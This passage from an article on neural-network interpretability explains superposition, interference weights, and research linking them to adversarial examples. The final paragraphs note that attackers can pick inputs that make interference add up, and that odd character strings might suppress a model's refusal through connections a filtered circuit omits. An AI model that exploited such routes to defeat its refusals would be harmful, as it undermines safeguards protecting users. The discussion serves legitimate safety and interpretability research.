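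Hänni and colleagues proved that a researcher can read every pairwise AND from a wide enough network with random weights. Newgas found a similar pattern of output weights when the first layer stayed at its random starting values. A search for computed features could therefore find thousands that no later layer uses.

### Interference that reinforces the signal

Interference can also carry part of the signal when features tend to occur together, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reported in March 2026. The researchers trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages and then recover them. The vocabulary had 10,000 common words, and one of the networks had 1,000 dimensions. The output for word i is

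ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present, wᵢ is its direction, and the sum over all the other words is the interference.

Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together. The network could give them the same direction, each with a squared length of 0.5. When they appear, "Christmas" receives 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from "December", for the correct total of 1. The squared lengths also total 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own direction of length one. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights, therefore favours the shared direction.

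In real text, "December" often appears without "Christmas", and the "Christmas" feature would then receive a false signal of 0.5. The network can reduce such errors with a negative bias and a ReLU, so it can use helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference. In the trained network, "December" helped recover "Christmas". The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they accompany, and the months' contributions to "Christmas" cancelled out if all twelve were present.

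Networks rely more on helpful interference when they have to compress their inputs more tightly. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions kept the circle. With six to ten dimensions, they placed the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. In the word networks, groups of related words were clear at 200 dimensions but weaker at 800, unless the researchers added weight decay.

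A filter designed to recover the ideal identity circuit would delete the connection from "December" to "Christmas", which would make the network's predictions worse. A filter based on the loss would keep it, along with many similar connections between related words. This could be one reason so many virtual weights in the one-layer language model help slightly.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between incidental and structural interference. Interference is incidental when a network stores unrelated features in the same dimensions because they rarely occur together. It is structural when the shared dimensions represent a real relationship between features, such as the order of the days of the week. Researchers would want to undo incidental interference, but removing structural interference would lose information about how the features are related.

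### Can safety work ignore interference weights?

Olah and colleagues think that whether interference is only noise may depend on the purpose of the analysis. Someone who wants to know what a model was trained to do is looking for connections that training favoured, and interference weights are mostly by-products. They therefore consider it quite likely that alignment research can ignore these weights, or at least that they matter much less than real ones. But they are not fully convinced, and write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They think the answer could determine whether a global analysis of a network is possible.

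The case for ignoring interference weights is fairly strong for behaviour that appears regularly. A strategy that a model follows across many situations has to depend on connections that affect its output in those situations, and most interference weights, like the one from "IN" to "utions", have almost no effect.

Interference that is small on average can still cause rare, serious failures. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studAies how many dimensions a network needs to read every pairwise AND from features stored along random directions. In a certain range of widths, as the number of features grows, the chance that every output is correct approaches 100 per cent, yet the expected number of errors grows without limit. This happens because all the outputs read the same stored features, so a rare failure can make an enormous number of them wrong at once.

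Interference weights are real connections, so an attacker who can choose inputs can look for one that makes their effects add up, instead of waiting for a rare failure.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network fail, such as a photograph with invisible noise that causes a classifier to mislabel it. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.06 each, positively or negatively. If each of the 100 changes by 0.05 in a random direction, their effects on the feature mostly cancel and typically total about 0.03. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can raise the total to 0.3. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that attackers can activate combinations of features that never occur in natural data, so the sparsity that normally limits interference no longer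 protects the network.

Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, but they hesitated to apply this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. When they increased superposition in toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions by making the features sparser, the models generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, made the models more robust and reduced superposition.

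In the image classifier ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition directly in a real model and see whether the model's robustness changed.

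In December 2025, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. They trained several kinds of image classifier, including ResNet-18, against attacks of different strengths. The tasks had between two and ten classes. To measure superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation:

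effective number of features = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The result is 4 if four features have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one feature has nearly all of it. Dividing the result by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten. The effect shifted towards fewer features with each step up in the number of classes (slope −0.745, standard error 0.122), and towards more features in larger single-layer networks (slope 0.220, standard error 0.037, on a logarithmic scale of size). Networks with spare capacity seem to add features as a defence, while those without it seem to drop some. ResNet-18 lost up to half its effective features in early layers and gained up to four times as many in late ones.

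These results count against the simple claim that a network becomes robust by reducing superposition. Interference could still help attackers, since a network could store more features but arrange them so that the overlaps do less harm. The measurements also depend on how well the autoencoders recover the features. Bereska and colleagues call the link between superposition and robustness in their data a correlation, and say that showing causation would require experiments that change superposition directly.

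*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing features that are easy to attack, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi used toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, making 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6 and 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

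The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attacks. Each attack could change the input by 10 per cent of its average length. At the highest level of sparsity, that is about 1, or five times the largest value a weak feature could have. Elimadi also chose the four levels because adversarial training had consistently dropped more features than ordinary training in that range. The experiment shows that adversarial training can cause a toy model to store fewer features, but not that superposition made the model vulnerable, because Elimadi changed the training and didn't change the superposition directly.

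The best evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is still Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment. They varied sparsity, but this also changed the data they attacked the models on. For real image classifiers, researchers have found only a correlation, and its direction depends on the task and network size.

For safety work, whether an attacker can use superposition at all may matter more than whether it is the main cause of adversarial examples. A filtered circuit could correctly describe how a model refuses harmful requests, yet leave out accidental connections through which a strange string of characters suppresses the refusal. Olah and colleagues favour separating the real weights from the interference weights but keeping both, so that researchers can include the interference weights when they are relevant.
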